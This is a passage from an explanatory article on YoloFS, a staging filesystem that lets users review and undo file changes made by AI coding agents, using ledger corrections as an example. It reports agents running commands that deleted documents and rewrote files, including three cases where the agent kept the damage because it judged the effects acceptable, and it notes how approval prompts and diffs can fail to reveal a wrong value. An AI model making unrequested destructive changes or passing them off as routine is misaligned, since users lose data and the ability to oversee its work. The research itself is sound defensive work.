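| Codex | The harness asked the user in all 11 |

Codex's requests showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user could easily have approved the damage.

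In the formatting task with YoloFS, the agent saw that the command had deleted two documents and rewritten two source files. It returned to the earlier state, read the script and recognised that it was destructive. In the three tasks where the agent didn't correct the damage, the effects seemed to fit the job. One command copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of deployment. The other two changed configuration files, and the agent judged the new contents acceptable. The user could still have rejected all three changes before committing them.

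These results are promising, but the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues kept them small to make unexpected effects easier for the agents to notice. A command in a large project may change hundreds of files, and one wrong deletion would be much harder to spot among them.

#### Routine tasks

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying, deleting or searching for a file. Claude Code completed 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini. Codex also averaged 0.4 interruptions and completed 100% of the tasks.

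In the test, "don't ask again" was always selected when available, so a more cautious user would see more requests. Even so, fewer interruptions should reduce approval fatigue. Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle, since YoloFS read and wrote staged files about as fast as the ordinary Linux filesystem.

#### A wrong value in the right file

YoloFS is much better at exposing an unexpected file change than a wrong value in a file that was supposed to change. It lists the same three new files, supplies.csv, events.csv and equipment.csv, whether the agent sorts the ledger correctly or makes error A. The agent has no reason to travel back, and the user sees the three files they asked for.

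Showing the changed lines helps if the agent edits the ledger in place, because the comparison shows 1,240 next to 1,420. If the agent writes a new file instead, every line is an addition, and a payment of 1,420 looks like any other. In the two tasks with configuration files, the agent examined the contents and still accepted the changes, which suggests that even checking the contents may not be enough.

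Staging keeps the original ledger in place until the user commits, so a program can first compare every entry and block the commit if one has changed. After the commit, YoloFS no longer guarantees that the original survives. Undoing an error noticed months later therefore requires a backup or another saved version.

### When someone has already acted on the error

Restoring a file can't reverse what people did because of the bad edit. A patient may have received the wrong dose, or a manager may have cancelled an order. In these cases, the record should show both the error and the correction, because people may later need to explain why someone acted as they did.

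Correcting entries, which bookkeepers add instead of erasing a mistake, preserve both. Suppose the organisation paid Alder Ltd the correct 1,240, but the agent changed the ledger to 1,420 afterwards. The correction could look like this:

| Entry | Payee | Amount | Note |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Alder Ltd | 1,420 | Payment for leaflets |
| 6 | Alder Ltd | −1,420 | Reverses entry 1, which had the wrong amount |
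| 7 | Alder Ltd | 1,240 | Correct amount for leaflets |

The three entries add up to 1,240, so the total is right again. Anyone who finds an old report with 1,420 in it can see where that figure came from. The new entries need their own provenance records. A program that checks the ledger also has to recognise reversals, or it may count Alder Ltd's payment three times.

The correction is different if the organisation really did pay 1,420 because of the agent's mistake. The ledger then describes the payment accurately, and rolling it back to 1,240 would damage external consistency by making it disagree with the bank statement. The bookkeeper should leave the payment as it is and add an entry showing that Alder Ltd owes the organisation 180. When the refund arrives, another entry can settle the debt.

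People outside the organisation may need a correction as well. If the treasurer has sent a funder a report with the wrong Supplies total, new ledger entries won't change the funder's copy. The forward trace can show who received the report, but someone still has to send them a correction.
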